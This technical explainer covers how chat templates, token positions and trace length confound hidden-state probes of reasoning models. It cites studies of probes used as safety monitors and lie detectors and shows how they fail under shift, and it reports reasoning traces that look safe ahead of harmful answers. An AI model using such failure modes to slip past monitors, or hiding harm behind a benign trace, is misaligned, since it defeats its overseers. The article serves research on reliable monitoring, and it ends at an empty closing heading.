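# How prompt templates and token positions mislead probes of reasoning models

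## Hidden states, probes and the layout of a reasoning transcript

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Anyone can download the weights of some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so researchers can inspect the numbers inside them as they run. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers, with the model frozen, to predict a property such as harmful intent, deception or a wrong answer. Researchers hope to use probes as monitors that raise an alarm while the model is still working. But a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. In a reasoning model, the property of interest often correlates with simpler features, such as the fixed text around the prompt, a token's position in the working, or the working's length, and a probe that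 has learned one of those can still score very well.

A simpler monitor would read the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the model generates before its final answer. But a trace can differ from its answer in harmfulness. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models on two collections of safety prompts, WildGuardMix and Aegis, and found such mismatches in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The body of the paper defines a mismatch as a safe-looking trace with a harmful answer, though a caption seems to count the reverse as well. The harm labels come from another model, so some of the mismatches may be labelling errors.

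A monitor that reads only text will tend to miss a harmful answer that follows a safe-looking trace, which is the main reason for looking at the model's hidden states instead. But with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained caught only about 40% of the mismatched cases.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes two tokens, "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, an English token covers three or four characters. Models also use control tokens to mark structure, such as the end of a document or the start of a speaker's turn.

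The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, the smaller has 24, and each hidden state in both models consists of 2,880 numbers. The smaller model averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. That makes at least 480,000 hidden states for one problem, or about 1.4 billion numbers. Rather than train a small classifier on all of them, the researcher picks a probe site, which is the layer and the token or tokens whose hidden states the probe reads.

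In the models at issue here, information flows only forward along the text. Write h(l, t) for the hidden state at layer l and token t. Then, leaving out the details of each layer's machinery,

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + update( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) )

The list inside the brackets stops at t at every layer, so a later token cannot affect an earlier hidden state. Suppose the same question gets a harmful answer on one run and a refusal on the next. A probe that reads the end of the question must give both runs the same score, because the hidden states there are the same. It can predict the answer only to the extent that the question determines it.

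Earlier text can influence every later hidden state. For example, developers set gpt-oss's reasoning effort with a short line in the opening instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", and higher settings produce longer traces on average. That line comes before the whole trace, so a probe reading any reasoning token may pick up the setting as well as the property the researcher meant to measure.

### Linear probes and AUROC

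The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along that direction. The probe predicts that the property is present when the score is high.

Researchers usually find w and b in one of two ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to minimize the total penalty on the training examples. The penalty is −log p for an example that has the property and −log(1 − p) for one that lacks it, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The difference-of-means method computes w directly as m₁ − m₀, where m₁ is the average hidden state of the positive examples and m₀ is the average for the negative examples. A natural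 choice of b is −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2, which makes the score zero halfway between the two averages.

In a toy model whose hidden states have only two numbers, if harmful prompts average (3, 5) and harmless ones (1, 4), the probe has weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −8.5. A new prompt with hidden state (3, 4) scores 6 + 4 − 8.5 = 1.5, so the probe classes it as harmful. If the second number happens to track prompt length, and the harmful training prompts were a little longer, the arithmetic is the same, so length gets a weight of 1 and contributes to every score.

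Logistic regression has the same weakness, and a second one that comes from its flexibility. When there are fewer training examples than numbers in a hidden state, it can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's score on its training data therefore means very little, so researchers report scores on held-out examples. Some probes are nonlinear. Chrabąszcz and colleagues train a small neural network for each layer and a further step that combines the networks' outputs, so they don't need the usual search for the best single layer.

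The standard measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. For example, if two harmful cases score 2.1 and 0.3, and two harmless cases score 0.8 and −1.0, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs. The exception is 0.3 against 0.8, so AUROC is 0.75. The constant b doesn't affect AUROC because it shifts all the scores equally.

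An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. For example, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe of Gemma-4-12B on WildGuardMix. It reached 0.862 on the WildGuardMix test set but 0.307 on Aegis, where it usually ranked a harmless case above a harmful one. Flipping the sign of the score would give 0.693 on Aegis, but a monitor's operator would have to know in advance to do this. AUROC also ignores how rare the positive cases are. This makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can overstate how useful a monitor is when it has to find one bad case among many thousands.

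### A transcript, token by token

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Software turns a list of messages into that sequence with a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that wrap the system turn (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turn and the assistant's turn (the model's own). In *Chat templates*, Hugging Face compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers, and says that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. So a researcher who wants hidden states typical of normal use has to include the template.

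A template token is any token that comes from the template rather than from the user or the model. It can be a special marker or an ordinary token. In Qwen's format, the template opens each turn with a special marker, then adds the speaker's role ("user" or "assistant") and a line break, which are both ordinary tokens.

Reasoning models add a pair of thinking delimiters, the special tokens or tags that open and close the reasoning trace. DeepSeek's guide to the prompt format of its V4 models gives a short, complete example in which the user asks for the sum of two and two. The table shows this example from start to end and marks the usual probe sites.

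| Piece of the transcript | What stands there | Who supplies it | Usual probe site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | Marker for the beginning of the sequence | Template | |
| System turn | An instruction to be a helpful assistant | Developer | |
| User turn: marker | Marker that opens the user's turn | Template | |
| User turn: text | The question | User | Last instruction token (the final token of the question) |
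| Assistant header | Marker that opens the model's turn | Template | |
| Opening delimiter | Tag that opens the reasoning | Template | Last prompt token |
| Reasoning | A remark that the arithmetic is simple | Model | Ends of reasoning steps; pool over the whole trace |
| Closing delimiter | Tag that closes the reasoning | Model | Closing delimiter |
| Answer | The sum | Model | |
| End token | Marker for the end of the model's turn | Model | |

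The start token, the two turn markers and the opening delimiter are template tokens. The closing delimiter is harder to classify because its form is just as fixed, but here the model generates it, which determines when the reasoning stops.

Other models follow the same outline, but their templates supply different parts of it. In *Fix chat_template crash when assistant message omits the `content` key*, qgallouedec reproduces the DeepSeek-R1 template from a user's copy of the model. That template supplies the opening tag and then a line break. The original, switchable version of Qwen3 writes the opening tag itself, whereas the later thinking-only version gets it from the template, as Qwen's *Quickstart* explains. For gpt-oss, the prompt on OpenAI's page for its formatting library ends with the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

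| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (switchable version) | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Line break after the opening tag | Line break after the word "assistant" | The word "assistant" |
| Start of reasoning | Opening tag, from the template | Opening tag, from the model | Header naming the "analysis" channel, from the model |
| End of reasoning | Closing tag | Closing tag, a single token | End-of-message marker, then a new header naming the "final" channel |
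| End of answer | End-of-sentence marker | End-of-turn marker | Return marker |

The gpt-oss format has no closing tag for reasoning. It sorts the model's messages into channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most calls to outside tools, and "final" for the answer. To separate reasoning traces from answers, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, treat the switch to the final channel as the counterpart of the closing tag in R1 and Qwen3. This works well for cutting text, but researchers using a probe still have to choose which token to read, because the switch takes six tokens (the end-of-message marker, a start marker, "assistant", a channel marker, "final" and a message marker), each with its own hidden state. The end-of-message marker is also not specific to reasoning, since it closes the system and user messages too.

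A closing delimiter does not prove that any reasoning took place. When a developer switches Qwen3's reasoning off, the template inserts an opening and a closing tag with nothing between them, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes. DeepSeek's V4 template does the same job by putting a closing tag straight after the assistant header. Operators can also cut reasoning short. Qwen publishes code that stops the model at a set number of tokens, appends a sentence about limited time and closes the block. In all these cases, the closing delimiter is the same token that the model generates when it ends its own reasoning.

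Anyone who runs a saved transcript back through the R1 template to collect hidden states will lose the reasoning, because the template deletes everything up to the closing tag from an ordinary stored reply. It does this to keep old reasoning out of later turns. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI likewise tells developers to remove reasoning traces from past turns. The end marker in gpt-oss also changes. An OpenAI employee explained in a discussion of the template that the model ends a live answer with the return marker, but the stored copy should have the ordinary end-of-message marker in later turns.

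### Where probes read

The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text. The last prompt token is the final token before the model starts to generate, and by then the model has also processed whatever the template puts after the question. Both come before the trace, so their hidden states can't reflect anything in it. They suit a monitor that has to judge a request before the model starts reasoning. The last prompt token is a different token in each of the three models compared above. Template tokens can hold information of their own, so a result from this position in one model may not carry over to another.

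Probes at the ends of reasoning steps track the reasoning as it progresses. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He et al., 2025) describes a method that divides the trace into short, coherent chunks and reads the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each. A small neural network uses that state to estimate the probability that the model's intermediate answer is already correct, and once the probability passes a threshold, the system ends the reasoning to save computation. Each of these hidden states reflects the prompt and all the reasoning so far, as does the hidden state at the closing delimiter, which falls between the completed trace and the answer.

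Pooling combines many tokens into one reading, by taking the mean or the maximum of their hidden states or scores, or by learned weights. A pool over the whole trace has to wait for the trace to end. To get a running score, Chrabąszcz and colleagues first pass each hidden state through a small network, which gives a vector z, and then keep the largest value seen so far in each of its entries:

z̄(t) = max over i ≤ t of z(i)

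The score at token t then depends only on tokens up to t, so a monitor can update it as the model writes. In their tests, pooled readings detected harmful answers much better than readings of the last token alone.

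## When a probe's signal counts as spurious

Suppose a probe for harmful intent reaches an AUROC of 0.95, and we want to know what it has learned. Y is the dataset label, here "harmful" or "harmless". C is the property the researcher wants the probe to read. Z is a nuisance feature, such as trace length, token position, chat template or prompt format. The hidden state h carries both C and Z. Training uses only h and Y, so nothing in it favours C over Z.

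### What makes a feature a confound

Z is a confound for a probe of C when three conditions hold:

1. Z goes with the label in the data: P(Z | Y = 1) ≠ P(Z | Y = 0).
2. The probe can recover Z from h at the chosen probe site.
3. Z is no part of what the label means. If Z changed and C stayed the same, the correct label would stay the same too.

The same feature can therefore be a confound in one dataset but not in another. If a researcher balances the lengths of harmful and harmless traces, length stops being a confound, even though the hidden states still encode it. Confounds are also a well-known problem in brain imaging. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) explains that when other variables confound the one of interest, it is unclear which source of information drives the decoder's performance.

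The third condition concerns meaning and is the hardest to apply. It depends on whether changing a feature alone would change the correct label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) uses the reverse test, in which a feature belongs to a concept C if changing C in the input changes the feature. That test works for most wording and formatting, but length is harder to classify. A model that has made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover, in which case changing C changes the length, and length counts as part of the concept. But changing the length alone wouldn't change the correct label, since padding a correct trace doesn't make it wrong.

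*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a probe meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe separates the suspect questions from a reference set. If no leak took place, someone who reads only the questions should do no better than chance at guessing which set each came from. This suits leaked questions, because a question's wording doesn't show whether it was in the training data. Harmful intent often does show in the wording, so a probe of the prompt would have nothing to find in a dataset that passed Braun's test. For most monitors, it is enough that Z doesn't predict the label.

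### Z alone, a mixture, or part of the meaning

A probe may read only a confound, such as which benchmark a problem came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems from three benchmarks, with its thinking mode switched off. They labelled all problems from one benchmark deductive, those from another inductive and those from the third abductive (finding the best explanation). A probe at the last input token predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels divide the problems identically. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, so the probe could have predicted the labels without detecting anything about reasoning.

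Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation, but their test can't show this. They subtracted whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and accuracy fell to chance. Subtracting the benchmark also subtracts any linear difference between the types of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance whether or not format explained the whole separation. When the property being probed and the confound are identical in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them.

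Mixtures of C and Z are probably more common. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested lie-detection probes that seem to read such mixtures. Llama 3.3 70B answered factual questions in one short sentence, without a reasoning trace, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone reveals which answers are false, and most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. When the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, the score of one probe, which reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The system prompt may not explain the whole fall, because the true answer was now also the less likely of the two and disobeyed the prompt.

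The score of another probe, trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. It still ranked true answers higher when they went against the character's instructions, so it must pick up something close to truth. But when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it, the probe scored 0.032 because it usually ranked the false answer higher.

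Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin classifier can use Z even when C is easy to read. Such a classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training runs long enough. Take one positive example at (C, Z) = (1, 1) and one negative at (−1, −1). The clean boundary C = 0 and the tilted boundary C + Z = 0 both classify the examples correctly. The clean boundary lies at a distance of 1 from each example and the tilted one at √2, so max-margin training selects the tilted one. It gives Z as much weight as C, although Z does not improve accuracy. The proof requires only that Z separate the examples nearest to the clean boundary.

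Sometimes Z is part of what the label means. If Y is "the trace ran over its token budget", length is the property, and a probe that reads length is correct. Other labels are positions in the trace. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) searched wrong traces from Qwen3 in thinking mode for the step after which fresh continuations almost never reached the right answer. These steps tend to fall late, so a probe can legitimately use position to find them. But the probe is worth running only if it beats a rule that guesses a late step from the trace's length alone, and none of their single probes located the step more accurately than that rule.

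Z can also be an effect of the labeled property. For example, a model that saw a question in training is more likely to answer it correctly. Braun argues that a probe reading hidden states after the correct answer can separate leaked questions from new ones by how well the model predicts that answer. Matching the two sets for difficulty doesn't help, because the leak itself creates the difference. Such a probe might well find the leaked questions, but it would only detect that the model does well on them, and the researcher wants to know why the benchmark score is high. Braun therefore reads the hidden states before the answer.

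### A worked example

Let h consist of two numbers, one for C and one for Z. Harmful cases average 1 higher than harmless ones along C and 4 higher along Z, so the class means differ by Δ = (1, 4). Within each class, each number has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

With weights w, a harmful case scores w·Δ more than a harmless one on average. Each score has variance ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w, so the difference between two independent scores has variance 2‖w‖². AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

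AUROC = Φ( w·Δ / (√2 ‖w‖) )

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The ratio w·Δ/‖w‖ is largest when w points in the same direction as Δ, so the optimal linear direction is (1, 4), with ‖w‖ = √17 ≈ 4.12. The difference-of-means method gives these weights.

In the training data, w·Δ = 1×1 + 4×4 = 17. Dividing by √2 × 4.12 gives 2.92, so AUROC is Φ(2.92) = 0.998. If Z no longer differs between the classes, the gap is (1, 0), w·Δ is 1, and AUROC is Φ(0.17) = 0.57. If Z reverses, the gap is (1, −4), w·Δ = 1 − 16 = −15, and AUROC is Φ(−2.57) = 0.005. A probe on C alone has w = (1, 0) and an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 in all three settings.

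| Gap between class means (C, Z) | Mixed probe, w = (1, 4) | C alone, w = (1, 0) | Z alone, w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: (1, 4) | 0.998 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Z no longer differs: (1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Z reverses: (1, −4) | 0.005 | 0.76 | 0.002 |

When Z no longer predicts the label, the mixed probe does much worse than the probe on C alone, even though both use C, because its large weight on Z now adds only noise. For the probe's predictions to fully reverse, Z's relationship to the label must also reverse, which is one possible reason for results below 0.5 on real data.

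When a surface baseline is already close to perfect, a probe's small margin over it is weak evidence that C is missing. In the training row, Z alone scores 0.9977 and the mixed probe 0.9982, so the hidden state appears to add nothing, although C by itself ranks 76% of pairs correctly.

### Spurious for a claim, useful for a monitor

A probe that relies on prompt length is not evidence that a model represents harmful intent, however high its score, but a probe used as a monitor only has to predict harmful intent. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a similar distinction in neuroscience, where engineers decode brain activity to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb without inferring anything about how the brain works.

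In the worked example, the mixed probe is a much better monitor than the probe on C alone as long as Z keeps its link with harm. If the gap along Z in deployment is δ, the ratio w·Δ/‖w‖ is (1 + 4δ)/√17 for the mixed probe and 1 for the probe on C alone. The mixed probe remains better until δ falls to (√17 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.78, about a fifth of its training value. It performs worse than chance once δ is below −0.25.

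AUROC understates this risk because it doesn't depend on a threshold, while a working monitor uses a fixed one. Say the harmless cases in training average (0, 0) and the harmful ones (1, 4), and the operator sets the threshold halfway between their mean scores, at 8.5. Suppose the monitor is then used in a setting where both harmless and harmful cases average 4 along Z, perhaps because every task there needs a long trace. Harmless cases now score 16 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.1, so the monitor wrongly flags roughly 97% of them.

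The operator needs to know what determines Z and whether it will change. A developer can shorten gpt-oss traces by editing one line of the opening instructions, and an attacker can reformat a harmful request, but a chat template stays the same until somebody updates the software. If Z is visible in the text, as length and format are, a baseline that uses only surface features can probably do the probe's job without access to hidden states.

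### From a high score to a claim about the model

Claims about the model usually rest on a short argument:

1. The probe separates held-out cases.
2. So the hidden state encodes the property.
3. So the model uses the property.

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken good probe performance to show the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms.

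The first premise can be true and still be weak evidence, because held-out cases usually come from the same collection and share its confounds. Braun discusses a probe by Liu and colleagues meant to recognize texts from a model's training data. It scored 0.698 on Wikipedia passages, where the two classes came from different periods and so differed in topic and style. It scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both classes came from the same dataset. The models and texts also differed between these tests, so the dates may explain only part of the drop.

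A probe can separate the labels even if h doesn't encode them, because h may encode Z, which correlates with the label. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tried to rule this out for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. Many benchmarks mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so "correct" and "old" become nearly the same label. Kazei added obscure older facts that the model often gets wrong, and also required each probe to beat the strongest of four baselines that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, its subject or the year it mentions.

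With Qwen3-1.7B's thinking switched off, the probe for correct answers beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test splits. A probe that separated refusals from confident wrong answers had a larger margin of 7.4 points, and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. Kazei warns that small margins are biased upwards, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four options.

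A powerful probe can also reach high accuracy by learning a linguistic property from surface patterns or memorized examples, even if the model never encoded that property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists this among the alternative explanations of high accuracy. Control tasks, which retrain the probe on random labels, help to detect it.

Even if h does encode C, the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these encoders with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and did about as well on encoders trained on ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the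 encoders started with, since probes reached only 60 to 63% on encoders that started from random vectors. These encoders were far simpler than today's models, but a modern language model learns from all kinds of text, so its hidden states probably contain plenty of information that it doesn't use for a given answer.

The best place to decode a property doesn't have to be the place where the system uses it. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of motion in the visual system. Most cells in area MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet brain-scan decoders read motion better from the primary visual cortex. Similarly, the layer with the highest probe score isn't necessarily the one that matters to the model's answer.

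*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that probing alone cannot show that a model depends on the information a probe finds, so researchers have to intervene. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states along the refusal direction, which made the model begin every answer with a typical refusal phrase. But only about a third of these answers were real refusals, the same share as when Kazei forced the opening words and left the hidden states alone. The direction does affect behaviour, but it seems to control how an answer opens more than whether the model refuses.

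*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's three criteria for saying that a system represents a property: its internal states carry information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the states could in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion suggests a way to check a probe's errors. If a probe for harmful intent wrongly flags some harmless requests, and the model tends to refuse those same requests, the model itself may be misrepresenting them as harmful.

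### Can a hidden state hold more than the text?

The model computes h from the text, so in one sense a probe cannot know more than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this precise in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let X be the text up to the token that the probe reads. Since h is a function of X, the data-processing inequality says that

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

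where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If no two texts produce the same hidden state, the two sides are equal. They conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the model.

This holds even when the label is about the model itself. Whether Qwen3 will get a problem wrong depends on its weights, but the theorem's ideal reader already knows how often each text leads to a wrong answer. A real text classifier has to learn this from a limited number of examples.

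The usual reply is that computation can make information easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare an encrypted message with its decrypted version. Both contain the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted one. They define usable information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader may use:

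I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty, −log p, that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information, which can't be increased by processing X. Processing X can increase the difference when V contains only linear probes.

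For example, suppose the text contains two random bits, a and b, and Y is 1 when they differ. A linear probe on (a, b) has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights. If some layer also computes the product ab, a linear probe on (a, b, ab) can predict Y perfectly, because Y = a + b − 2ab. The layer has added no information about Y, but it has computed the nonlinear term that a linear probe can't.

Some evidence suggests that real hidden states help in this way. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, predicted which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. A stronger text classifier might narrow the gap. Pimentel and colleagues accept that hidden states may make information easier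 to extract, but note that ease of extraction is hard to define.

So any claim that a probe detects more than the text reveals has to name the text baseline it was compared with. It also matters whether the probe and the baseline catch the same cases, so conditional probing measures what h adds to a predictor that already has the baseline's features (*Conditional probing* (2021) gives the formal version). On reasoning traces from Qwen3 in thinking mode, Subhnil and colleagues compared a probe for correct answers with a classifier that used eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracks. The probe scored 0.81 with both the 4B and 8B models, while the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77. Both differences fell short of the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance, but adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the predictions.

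## How hidden states record position in a reasoning trace

Restatements of the problem tend to come early in a reasoning trace, so a probe can use position to find them, just as it can for late errors. But "position" can mean several things. In the table's example, a 200-token prompt ends with the opening delimiter and is followed by a 1,000-token trace and the closing delimiter. The table gives the position of the trace's 250th token, which belongs to the third reasoning step, under each meaning.

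| Measure | Value in the example | Depends on later text? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute index (count from the start of the sequence) | 450 | No |
| Relative position (index in the trace divided by trace length) | 0.25 | Yes |
| Step number | 3 | No |
| Distance from the opening delimiter | 250 | No |
| Distance to the closing delimiter | 751 | Yes |

Hidden states can't reflect later tokens, so a probe can recover a token's relative position in the trace, or its distance to the closing delimiter, only as well as the text so far predicts how much more the model will write.

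Some researchers hold position constant by design. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trains a separate probe for each token position and layer to predict the value of a variable in an arithmetic problem. It counts positions from the start of the chain of thought, so the tokens of the problem have negative positions. Each probe receives hidden states from only one position, so it can't use position to predict the value. This suits problems with a fixed layout, but in free-form reasoning the 250th token may belong to the set-up in one trace and to the conclusion in another.

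### How position gets into a hidden state

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens it combines, so developers usually supply position explicitly. GPT-3 has a learned vector for each index and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer, which puts the absolute index directly into the hidden state. Other schemes act inside attention. ALiBi lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance, and the rotary encodings used in Llama and Qwen3 also make attention depend on distance.

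Language models learn token positions even without positional encodings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sequences of 1,024 tokens without giving it position information. They then trained a small neural network on each layer's hidden states to predict each token's index. The predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, but position could be recovered within four layers. By the middle layers, the predictions were about as accurate as those for a model with learned position vectors.

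Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model in effect counts the earlier tokens, since each token can attend only to those before it. An attention layer could do this simply. If one entry of the vector is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, part of the layer could average this entry over all t tokens so far and get 1/t, which records the index. Neighboring positions are much easier to distinguish early on, because 1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009 while 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by a millionth. The position probe was also more accurate near the start of the sequence.

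Two further results support the conjecture. When Haviv and colleagues trained a model that attends in both directions without position encodings, it failed to learn. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 147, compared with about 4 for models with encodings. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes can recover position even from an untrained network given random input vectors, and recover it better when the network has more layers. Probes therefore don't need the text's content to recover position. A later account, *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), attributes the effect to the similarity of nearby embeddings. These were all small research models, but today's reasoning models have the same one-way attention, so changing the position encoding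 wouldn't keep position out of their hidden states.

Hidden states can also record position through the usual order of content. A trace on a mathematics problem tends to begin with the given facts and end with the answer, so a hidden state that reflects the current sentence's role also reflects roughly where that sentence falls in the trace.

Hidden states record step numbers through all these routes. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. The versions were a base model, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Linear probes read the hidden state at the token just before each "Step" marker. They identified Step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, perhaps because the token before it is usually the end of the prompt and so barely varies.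 Accuracy for Step 5 was lower, at 58 to 77% before the first layer, and rose above 90% only after layer 6.

The probes also worked on solutions that the chat model wrote in its own format, with best-layer accuracies of 83 to 93%. Accuracy was about the same when Sun and colleagues kept only the solutions without step markers, and they conclude that the probes read reasoning progress rather than formatting. The transfer shows that the probes don't need the word "Step". But the fourth paragraph of a solution has a higher index than the second in any format, so a probe that reads the index would transfer too.

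### Probes for progress

If a hidden state predicts relative position, the model might be tracking how close it is to an answer. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) argue in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* that it is. They collected traces from two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, labelled every token with its relative position, and fitted a linear regression to predict that position from the last layer's hidden states. The predictions were accurate enough to use for a progress bar.

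They observe that the predicted progress often drops when the model starts to check its answer by another method. A simple token counter would not produce these drops, so the probe must be picking up something besides the token index. That could be the vocabulary of checking, since certain words shift the prediction in a consistent direction.

Eisenstadt and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding αθ to the hidden state h, where θ is the probe's weight vector and α sets the strength. With α = 100, the larger model solved 100 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark within 512 tokens, up from 36 without the intervention. They take this as evidence that the direction helps control the model's behavior rather than only correlating with it.

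But they made the edit after the last attention layer. From there, leaving out a final normalization, the model only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix U to get a score for each possible next token:

U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ

The term αUθ is the same at every point in the trace, so the edit raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary by a fixed amount. Because θ points towards hidden states typical of late tokens, the edit probably raises the scores of words that conclude an argument. That would shorten traces even if the model never used an estimate of its progress.

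Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, are more cautious. They generated traces for about 25,000 mathematics questions with three small reasoning models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They divided each trace into ten equal bins and trained linear probes to predict which bin a token was in. On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 27 to 36%, depending on the model and layer (chance is 10%). The best probe, at a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was off by about 1.1 bins on average. On traces above 16,000 tokens, which they had kept out of training, accuracy fell to 13 to 25%.

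The paper does not treat this as conclusive evidence that the models track progress towards a solution. The labels come from a token's index and the trace's length, so a probe can do well by combining the index with an estimate of the typical length. Such a probe should also be less accurate on long traces. No training trace exceeded 16,000 tokens, so token 8,000 always fell at or after the halfway point. In a trace of 32,000 tokens it falls at 25%, and a probe that relies on the index will put it in the wrong half. The drop in accuracy fits this explanation, though long traces may also contain kinds of reasoning that the training traces did not.

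Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also compared probes with rules that use only the index and typical trace lengths. The table shows the average error on benchmark traces shorter than 16,000 tokens, in percentage points of trace length.

| Model | Best of six probes | Best rule from index and typical length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.2 | 23.7 |

If the tested tokens were spread evenly, guessing 50% every time would give an error of about 25 points. The index and typical length account for most of the DeepScaleR probe's improvement over this baseline, but little of the Qwen3-0.6B probe's. The comparison is slightly uneven because using average lengths from the test traces helps the rules, while choosing the best of six probes helps the probes. Three of the six Qwen3-0.6B probes did worse than the rule.

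Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same partial trace can have continuations of different lengths. The researchers stopped traces partway and generated eight continuations from each stopping point. The point's relative position in the full trace varied between continuations by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. The hidden state at the stopping point is identical in all eight runs, so no probe reading it could have a much smaller average error. The probes' errors are considerably larger, so there is probably more to predict than they found.

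### Position-only baselines

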